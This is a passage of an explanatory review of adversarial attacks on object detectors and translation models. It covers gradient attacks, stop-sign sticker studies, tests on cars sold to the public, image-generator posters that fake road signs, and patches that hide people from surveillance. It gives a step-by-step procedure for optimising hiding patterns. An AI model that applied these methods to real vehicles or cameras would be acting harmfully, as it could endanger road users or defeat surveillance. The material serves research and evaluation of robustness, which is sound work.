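# Adversarial attacks on object detection and machine translation: demonstrations, real-world use and the skill required

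## What adversarial attacks are, and how detectors and translators work

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input or training data that makes the system err. For example, a pattern stuck to a stop sign can make a car's camera system miss the sign, and a few altered letters can make a translation program garble a sentence that a human reader would still understand. Ordinary mistakes caused by fog, glare or bad spelling are not attacks, because nobody set out to cause them.

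Spam filters were among the early targets of adversarial attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates work on fooling the filters' linear classifiers to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found a general way to compute inputs that fool a model, and Szegedy's group showed that the method worked on deep neural networks. By NIST's count, researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

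### How an object detector works

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds, and gives each box a class label ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*. The original version uses a single neural network to predict every box and class probability in one pass over the image, and it processes 45 frames a second. That speed suits it to driving, robotics and video surveillance, which *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists as uses.

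*Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026) describes how a later version, YOLO11, works. The network turns the image into grids of numerical features at three scales, for large, medium and small objects. At each grid position, it predicts a box, a score for whether an object is there, and a probability for each class. The software multiplies the object score by the class probability and discards predictions for which the result is below a threshold. Several boxes usually remain around the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates.

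Suppose the object score for a stop sign is 0.9 and the class probability is 0.8. The product is 0.72, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 reports the sign. If an attacker lowers the object score to 0.6, the product falls to 0.48 and the system no longer reports the sign, although "stop sign" is still by far the most likely class. The operator chooses the threshold. A higher one gives fewer false detections but more missed objects, as *About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) notes. The threshold also determines how much an attacker must lower the score to hide an object.

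A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. A hiding attack makes it miss an object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. Other attacks aim to make it mislabel an object or misplace the box around it. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* and found that researchers most often test attacks on YOLOv3, from 2018, and Faster R-CNN, from 2015, so much of the published evidence concerns old designs. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying each one.

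### How a machine translator works

Translation software first splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". From these numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could begin the translation. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the output. The model then computes new probabilities from the source text and the output so far, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the text. Because each choice affects the ones after it, a single wrong token near the start can cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

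Until a few years ago, the model behind such a service was typically a network built only for translation. Large language models, which can follow many kinds of written instruction, now do much of the translating. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were used in most of the 36 systems submitted that year to WMT, the field's main annual contest. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and won in 14 language pairs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which language models write a series of candidate translations and then vote on them in pairs.

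Public services have moved the same way. Yao (2025), a Google vice president, announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Google Translate would use Gemini for text, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 other languages. The older style of translation is still available. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes a "Fast" mode alongside the slower "Advanced" one, and the "Fast" mode translated a passage of French verse almost word for word.

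Because of this change, an attack that worked on a dedicated translation network in 2018 may do nothing to a language model. But a language model receives its instruction ("translate this into German") and the text to translate as one stream of tokens, which creates a vulnerability that the older networks did not have. The old weakness to odd spelling also remains. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best systems still struggle with non-standard input.

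### How an attacker computes a harmful change

An attack on a finished model through its input is an evasion attack. Most of them are attempts to solve one problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In slightly simplified notation:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d in S

The original input is x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y is the correct answer. The model is f, so f(x + d) is its output on the altered input. L is the loss, a number that is small when the output agrees with y and large when it does not. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the input to raise it. S is the set of changes d that the attacker can make. It may allow every pixel to shift by a tiny amount ε, or it may allow any colours inside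 one rectangle and no changes outside it. TheTL second case describes an adversarial patch, which is a printed or pasted pattern. In a street attack, the change must also work at different distances and angles and in different light. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer adds a term that rewards it.

An image with a hundred thousand pixels has too many possible d in S to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one number per pixel giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens pixels whose number is positive and darkens those whose number is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that the gradient's sign indicates. Projected gradient descent,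 the stronger method that Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps and returns to the nearest point in S whenever a step leaves it.

For example, a simple classifier might take an image of four pixels, multiply each pixel's value by a weight, add up the results and label the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero. In this example, the attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 0.1.

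| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 (stop sign) |
| Change d | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Altered value | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 (no stop sign) |

For a linear classifier, the best change lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels by exactly 0.1, only this one takes the score below zero. Random noise would usually fail because its effects on different pixels tend to cancel out.

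With four pixels, a change of 0.1 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the same change per pixel can move the score further when there are more pixels. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, changing each value by ε can move the score by ε × m × n. With 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.004 (about one brightness step in an ordinary digital image), the score moves by 6. In their test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% when every pixel could move by a quarter of its range, though people can still read such digits.

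Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. The method still works, so an attacker doesn't need to know why it does.

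Small, gradient-guided changes are harder to make to text than to images. A pixel can go from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but there is nothing halfway between "open" and "closed", and tokens with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated words. An attacker can still compute a gradient on the model's internal representation of a word, but it usually points to a place that matches no word. Attackers therefore search among discrete edits, such as swapped letters, synonyms or extra words, and keep those that make the model's output worse. According to NIST, the edit must also preserve the meaning of the text. If someone changes "open" to "closed" in the source and the translation changes to match, the translation is correct.

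### What the attacker controls and knows

Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker plants data in the training set so that the model learns an error. For example, an attacker might publish false translations on websites, hoping that a company will collect them as training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished product, but has to act before training and can seldom be sure that the planted data will be included.

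The other main difference between attacks is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If the outputs include only a final label, the search is harder. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. In intermediate, grey-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its learned values.

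An attacker without access to the target model's internals can also design an attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker holds, and then use it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, while a direct attack is designed on the target itself. The two models often share the same weakness, but the attack is less effective after the transfer. Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist attacks and found that it kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. For detectors the loss can be greater. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transferred poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer network design, although they tested only digital changes to images, not patches. A high score against a model on the researcher's own computer is therefore weak evidence about a product whose internals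 only the company knows.

### How researchers score an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but researchers differ on what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. Winter and colleagues give examples that use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. One mislabelling attack counted as successful if the wrong label appeared in a box with an IoU above 0.3 with the true one. In the evaluation of a hiding attack, a detection counted as correct only if its IoU was above 0.5 and its confidence passed a threshold that varied by detector, so the two success rates are not comparable. The unit also matters. If a sticker hides a sign in 80% of video frames, its success rate per frame is 80%, but a detector using a camera that takes 30 frames a second still detects the sign about six times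 a second.

Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds objects of one class, from 0 to 100%. It combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Successful hiding attacks and large numbers of false boxes both lower AP. Because a product also runs at only one threshold, a fall in AP from 90% to 40% does not show how often that product would miss a person.

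Older papers on translation attacks mostly report BLEU, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It counts how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. It does not measure meaning, so a wrong translation can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "the bridge is closed today", the output "the bridge is open today" shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with it. "Today the bridge remains shut", which is correct, shares only three words and one pair. A large fall in BLEU shows that an attack disturbed the output, but a small and dangerous change can barely affect the score.

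Researchers on translation quality have largely stopped relying on BLEU. The 2022 contest for translation metrics published its results under the title *Stop using BLEU*, cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026). According to *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a model from the company Cohere, even the neural metrics that replaced BLEU no longer track human judgement well, and the report's evaluators use a language model as judge instead. Automatic scores can still mislead. One system at WMT25 came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse when professional annotators judged it.

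### Three kinds of evidence

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model they run themselves, even if they print the adversarial pattern and point a camera at it. In a product test, researchers try an attack on a system that is on sale or in public service, such as a car or an online translator. Use in the wild means an attack for gain, concealment, protest or harm by someone who is not testing the system.

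Titles blur these distinctions. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues published a study of face recognition with the subtitle "Real and Stealthy Attacks". They printed patterned spectacle frames, photographed people wearing them indoors, and fed the pictures to networks that they ran themselves. The attack used physical objects, but they did not test it on a security system in use. The introduction to NIST's taxonomy later presented the result as a well-known case of people with glasses being "misidentified in high-security settings".

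People have also attacked face recognition systems in the real world. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim unemployment benefits in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. Federal prosecutors say the suspect in a later fraud case used wigs.

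## Stickers that hide stop signs, in the laboratory and on cars on sale

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could make an object detector miss a stop sign. They could already fool an image classifier by printing an altered picture and photographing it from close up. A road sign is a harder target because the camera's view of it changes as the car approaches. The sign grows from a few pixels across to hundreds, and the angle and light change, so a pattern computed for one view may not work in the next.

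### The dispute over printed signs

For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car window and used 100 of the pictures to compute attacks on the YOLO detector. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which correspond to a few metres from a full-size sign on the road. At 0.5 metres, the most effective attack cut the share of signs that YOLO detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the same attack had practically no effect, as YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

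The likely reason is that the pattern was fine-grained, and a camera with a fixed resolution captures less fine detail from farther away. When Lu and colleagues attacked a road-sign classifier instead, the computed patterns were coarser, and one worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. They concluded that a pattern works only over a small range of distances, so an approaching car would still recognise the sign in most frames. Their evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to remove, and none of the attacks took changes of distance into account. The paper left open whether someone could design an attack that did.

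At about the same time, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put posters and stickers on stop signs that made a classifier mislabel the signs from a range of distances and angles. The press reported this as a threat to self-driving cars. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the first group's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

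Evtimov's group had tested a classifier, and Lu's group had tested detectors. The classifier received pictures that the researchers had already cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. Its boxes seldom fit the sign exactly, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place in each box, and the surroundings also affect the result. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had fooled a detector with a physical object, and that there were good reasons to think it might be impossible.

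That position lasted about two months. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the same researchers, reported a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed. Eykholt's group and a team from Georgia Tech and Intel soon reported their own results.

### How to design a pattern for a moving camera

All three groups optimised a single pattern against many views at once. The Georgia Tech and Intel team, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted a technique for this from work on classifiers, where its name is expectation over transformation. For a hiding attack, and in simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern p that gives the smallest value of

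average over x and t of s(f(x with t(p) pasted in)) + c × D(p)

Here x is a background scene, and t is a random change to the sign's position, size and rotation. The detector is f, and s is the stop-sign score in its output. D(p) measures how far the pattern departs from a normal stop sign, and the attacker chooses the weight c. A larger c makes the pattern less noticeable, but it also works less often.

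In practice, the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker takes a flat image of a stop sign and marks the area that may change. For a poster, this is the whole face of the sign, and for stickers it may be two rectangles.
2. The software picks a street scene, pastes the sign into it at a random place, size and rotation, and in some versions adjusts the brightness to match.
3. The detector processes the scene, and the software records the stop-sign score. YOLOv2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells with five candidate boxes each, so there are 1,805 boxes, and the attack fails if even one of them passes the threshold with the label "stop sign".
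4. The software computes the gradient of that score for the pattern's colours and averages it over many scenes.
5. It changes the colours slightly to lower the average score, and returns to step 2. This may take hundreds or thousands of rounds.
6. The attacker prints the result and sticks it on a real sign.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) added two penalties to the quantity the software minimises. One discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. The other adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which pushes the software towards large, smooth blotches. Without this second penalty, the pattern was pixelated and worked less well from far away, the same problem Lu and colleagues had found with their A4 prints.

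The groups simulated the views differently. Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, and scaled the pattern to the brightness of each frame. Eykholt's group moved and rotated the sign digitally. Chen and colleagues simulated position, size and rotation but not the distortion of a sign seen from the side. When they photographed their three strongest signs from an angle of 60 degrees, the detector recognised every one as a stop sign. A pattern that survives one kind of change may not survive another, so an attacker has to guess the viewing conditions in advance.

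### What the early attacks achieved

Lu and colleagues reported the first success, though a limited one. They printed three patterns, stuck each on a real 30-inch stop sign and filmed it from a passing car. All three had worked reliably when pasted digitally into video, but on real signs two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, escaped detection, though the researchers noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. Chen and colleagues later commented that even a person would find that sign hard to see.

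Eykholt's group had more success. They filmed each altered sign for several seconds, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They had designed the patterns using YOLOv2, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well the attack transferred.

| Share of frames with no stop sign detected | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
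|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Success rates fell outdoors, and they fell most when the attack also had to transfer to a detector that the attacker had not studied. Of these cases, the closest to a real street attack is the test of stickers in daylight against such a detector, which missed the sign in fewer than one frame in five. Even the transfer figures may overstate the attack's success. Faster R-CNN ran with a confidence threshold of 80%, so a sign that it detected with 79% confidence counted as hidden, and the tables don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign.

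Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which used stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLOv2 detect stop signs that weren't there. The attack worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

Chen and colleagues ran the most convincing test of the period. They put an ordinary stop sign next to an altered one in a car park and drove towards both at 5 to 15 mph from about 200 feet (60 metres) away, filming with a phone on the windscreen. One altered sign was designed to make the detector Faster R-CNN see a person. Of 405 frames, the detector labelled the sign a person in 190 and a stop sign in one, and found nothing there in the other 214. It never recognised two other altered signs as stop signs, in videos of 445 and 367 frames. It detected the ordinary sign in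 every frame of all three videos, so poor filming can't explain the results.

These signs were conspicuous and mostly worked against only one detector. When Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs of one sign through seven other detectors, six found the stop sign in all 15. Another sign, designed to be mistaken for a ball, completely fooled one of the seven, so transfer between detectors was possible but hard to predict.

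By the middle of 2018, researchers had shown that a printed pattern can hide a stop sign from a detector throughout a car's approach, if the attacker has that detector to design the pattern on. It was less clear whether anyone would bother. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that putting a bag over the sign takes less effort and expertise, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

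### Three published attacks on four cars

None of these experiments involved a car's own software. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical product would use an off-the-shelf detector trained to find sports balls. Some researchers tried other physical attacks on cars. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes road markings that led a Tesla on Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic, and a translucent patch tried on a Tesla Model X. For a long time, the only evidence on whether printed patterns that hide or imitate road signs work against cars on sale came from two studies, each of one car model.

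Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each had traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs with a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the car's display. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers did not say which cars they used. They listed the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, one of which was a decoy.

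Wang's team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred from one research detector to another in tests with physical signs. RP2 came from Eykholt's group, SIB from a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE from a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues, who had reported success on one unidentified car. Wang's team designed each attack for two signs, the stop sign and the 25 mph speed limit sign, using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

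Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. The team drove past the sign three times for each combination.

They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. That meant before the car passed a stop sign, or as it passed a speed limit sign, since all three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only then. With unaltered signs, every car showed the sign on every run.

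| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | Car 2, stop sign, designed on Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | Car 2, stop sign, designed on YOLOv5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | Nowhere |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) | |

The two successful combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 failed on all three. The attack with the best published transfer rate did worst, so a high score on research models did not predict success on these cars. Fooling a car with one altered sign also did not mean that others would fool it. Car 2 missed the stop sign with two of the six altered patterns but showed it with the other four, and it read every altered speed-limit sign.

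The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The original papers scored the output of research detectors, mostly frame by frame, while Wang's team scored whole drives past a sign. A given attacker's chance of success may also differ from 6.67%, because it depends on what they know about the target car. An attacker who knew that the target was a Car 2, and could rehearse on one, would choose a combination that works and could expect to hide the stop sign nearly every time. If they put up one of the six stop-sign patterns without knowing which car would come past, they would usually fail.

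Car 2's result is also worrying because RP2 hid the sign from it on every run, despite having transferred to other research detectors less than 20% of the time. For this function, a product from a leading brand was easier to attack than the models that researchers download. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software, but they suggested that the manufacturer might use an older design or might have tuned the system to avoid false alarms. A higher detection threshold would reduce false alarms but also make real signs easier to hide. The team reported its findings to the manufacturers of all four cars.

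### How far the test can be generalised

The tests took place on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because it gave each camera more time to detect it. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes 22 seconds at 5 mph and 4.5 seconds at 25 mph on a residential street. But slow driving in bright light also gives the camera a sharp view of the pattern, which helps the attacker, so the net effect at normal speed is unknown.

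Wang and colleagues reproduced the three attacks themselves because none of the original teams had released its code. The copies seem to have been good. On the research detectors used in the original papers, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, and their version of SIB did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, though small differences in a pattern could matter more when an attack is transferred to another system.

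Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works on half of all drives would fail three times in a row about one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that work occasionally. The team explained that more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed between them. Earlier researchers had tried each attack on a car only once.

The weakest figure in the study is its estimate of coverage. Wang and colleagues tested four car models, but they write that their results can be generalised to at least 33.2% of the traffic sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this number, they added up the 2023 sales of all five brands on their list and divided by the number of cars sold that could have had such a system. The total includes the decoy brand, which they did not test. Without it, the figure falls to between about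 19% and 30%, depending on which brand is the decoy. Both calculations also assume that every model of a brand uses the same camera and software, so that any Toyota would behave like a Camry, and the study has no evidence for this.

### Why a car that remembers signs is harder to fool

While looking for reasons for the failures, Wang and colleagues found that Cars 2, 3 and 4 stored a sign together with its position and deleted it only after passing that position. They call this design feature, which Car 1 lacked, spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 all displayed the speed limit as they passed the spot, and Car 2 kept showing the stop sign until it had passed. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically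 holds an object for no more than about three seconds.

Eykholt's group had assumed that a real system would act on what it detected in the majority of frames. A car with spatial memorisation needs only one brief detection of the stop sign, so an attacker has to prevent even that.

Suppose that the car must detect a sign for t seconds before storing it. At speed v it covers v × t metres in that time, so an approach of d metres contains m = d / (v × t) moments at which the car could store the sign. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the probabilities that a hiding attack works at each moment. If it fails even once, the car stores the sign and displays it. When the moments are independent of one another, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is therefore the product

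h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

An appearing attack has the opposite advantage. If a₁, a₂ and so on are its chances at each moment, it fails only if it fails every time. Its overall chance of success is

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

An average success rate over frames can be misleading. An attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. It always fails as a hiding attack, because the car stores the sign while it is still far away, but always succeeds as an appearing attack.

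In a less extreme example, the approach consists of 20 independent moments. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance of working at each moment produces a false sign at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

This example assumes 20 independent moments, and both the independence and the number are open to question. Frames a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack either worked at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real approaches lie somewhere between that case and full independence. The number of moments is uncertain because Wang and colleagues found that one second was long enough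 for the three cars to store a sign, but did not test shorter times. A car at 25 mph covers the last 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. That gives about three moments if storing a sign takes a full second, and more than 50 if it takes a single frame from a camera recording 20 frames a second.

Wang's team rescored the published attacks on research detectors, averaging over this range of times and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2's success rate fell from an average of 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the whole approach. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and one such weak stretch is enough to make a hiding attack fail. After transfer to six other detectors, the success rate of the three hiding attacks together fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

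The same calculation reverses the ranking of two attacks from the SIB paper. The hiding attack looks stronger than the appearing attack when they are judged frame by frame. Over a whole approach, the appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1% on the detector it was designed for, and the scores after transfer are 64.2% and 12.4%. These values were calculated for research detectors with a hypothetical memory, and nobody measured them on a car.

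Memory can explain only part of why the attacks failed on the road. Car 1 resisted every attack without such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, had it. Differences between the cars' detectors, which outsiders can't inspect, must matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues describe spatial memorisation as one potential major factor.

### Appearing attacks made with image generators

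Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried appearing attacks on a car in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, is meant to make a poster that a car's software detects as a road sign but a person sees as street art or an advertisement.

DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The attacker describes a road sign but replaces its lettering with something else, such as a painted ghost. The software pastes the generated picture into road scenes, runs YOLOv5 on them, and adjusts the generator's starting noise and one of its other inputs until YOLOv5 detects the chosen sign with high confidence. A second score, from a model that compares pictures with text, keeps the picture close to the description. Without this score, the word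 "STOP" tended to reappear in the picture.

The method exploits a difference in how people and the detector recognise stop signs. People relied most on the text, while the detector relied more on shape and colour. In one of the team's experiments, only 19% of participants' answers identified a stop sign without its lettering, but the detector still found one in 82% of the images.

Ma's team printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5 detected a 5 km/h speed limit in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign was less reliable, at 85.4% in sun and 47.8% at night. In sunlight, the stop-sign poster also worked on six detectors that had not been used to design it, in between 64% and 100% of frames. In a digital comparison, the older SIB pattern scored 98.6% on the detector it was designed for and at most 20.4%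 on any of the seven others.

Ma and colleagues then drove two commercially available cars from unnamed leading brands past their posters on a sunny afternoon. They made ten runs for each arrangement, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side, while a passenger watched the car's display. Between runs they moved the car away so that the sign would not stay in its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

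This is much higher than the 6.67% in Wang's study, but the results don't conflict. Wang's team tried to hide signs, while Ma's team tried to create false ones, which the calculation above suggests is far easier on a car that stores what it detects. The newer patterns also transferred better between research detectors, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the car's memory and how much from the method.

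The results on real cars cover the 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" warning but not a stop sign, partly because one of the cars had no stop-sign function. The observer recorded what appeared on the display, so the test did not establish whether either car would have braked. In a driving simulator, a DiffSign stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten trials, while three versions of older attacks never did, because it detected them too late to react.

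The posters were only moderately inconspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought they might come across the picture in daily life. One program designed to remove adversarial patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another left 97% of genuine signs detectable, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded.

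### Attempts to improve transfer

Other recent work has tried to make patterns that carry over to unknown detectors, which most of the attacks in Wang's test failed to do. One obstacle, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), is that researchers usually design transferable patches on low-resolution photographs, and such patches tend to do poorly in the high-resolution scenes that driving systems process.

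In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch called AdvAD using two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They reasoned that a weakness shared by two different designs is more likely to exist in a third. During optimisation, the software keeps adjusting how much each detector counts, so that the patch does not become specialised for one of them. It also blanks out random parts of the patch, so that the effect does not depend on one small area, and varies the angle, size and lighting.

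The gain was limited. Zhu's team pasted patches onto the objects in a standard set of photographs and measured mean average precision, which is AP averaged over all classes. On SSD, the one detector not used in the design, mean average precision was 56.9% with a plain grey patch, 37.5% with the best earlier patch they compared, and 32.1% with AdvAD. On the two detectors used in the design, AdvAD gave 23.6% and 29.3%. These figures cover many kinds of everyday object, so they do not show how well the method would hide a road sign.

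Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on lorries in a driving simulator and printed it for use on real vehicles and indoors. For the printed patches, they give example pictures instead of success rates, and they report no test on a car's own recognition system.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) instead describes an attack on a single model that handles driving from the camera image to the planned path. A patch designed on one openly available model worked about as well on another, even after the researchers had trained the second model further to represent a car whose software had changed since the attacker obtained a copy. However, both models process the camera image with the same type of network, so the patch had to transfer between more similar systems than in the attacks on Wang's four cars. The target was also, again, a research model.

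## Printed patches and clothing that hide people from detectors

Unlike stop signs, which are flat, rigid and always the same shape, people differ in build, turn away from the camera and wear fabric that folds. A pattern that hides someone in one pose may therefore fail when they take a step. But people who want to hide can carry the pattern with them and choose which way to face.

### How a patch lowers the score for a person

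The first well-known design was a square of printed cardboard that a person holds in front of their body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (*Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, 2019) computed the pattern to fool the detector YOLOv2. They optimised it by pasting it onto people in many pictures, at different sizes and angles, much as the designers of stop-sign stickers did with signs.

An attacker can try to hide a person from YOLO by lowering the object score, the class probability for "person", or the product of the two. Thys and colleagues tried all three, and lowering the object score worked best, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. This is probably because a low object score removes the box, while a low probability for "person" can leave it in place under another label.

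A patch that covers only part of the torso can hide the whole person, probably because the network's strong responses to the patch outweigh its weaker responses to the head and legs. The network computes each box's scores from a wide area of the picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive activation of the network's internal features as a general property of patches.

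*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that pasting the patch into photographs reduced YOLOv2's AP for people from 100% to 25.5%. The starting value is 100% by convention, because researchers in this field often count whatever the detector finds in the unaltered picture as correct. The score therefore measures the patch's effect, not the detector's original accuracy.

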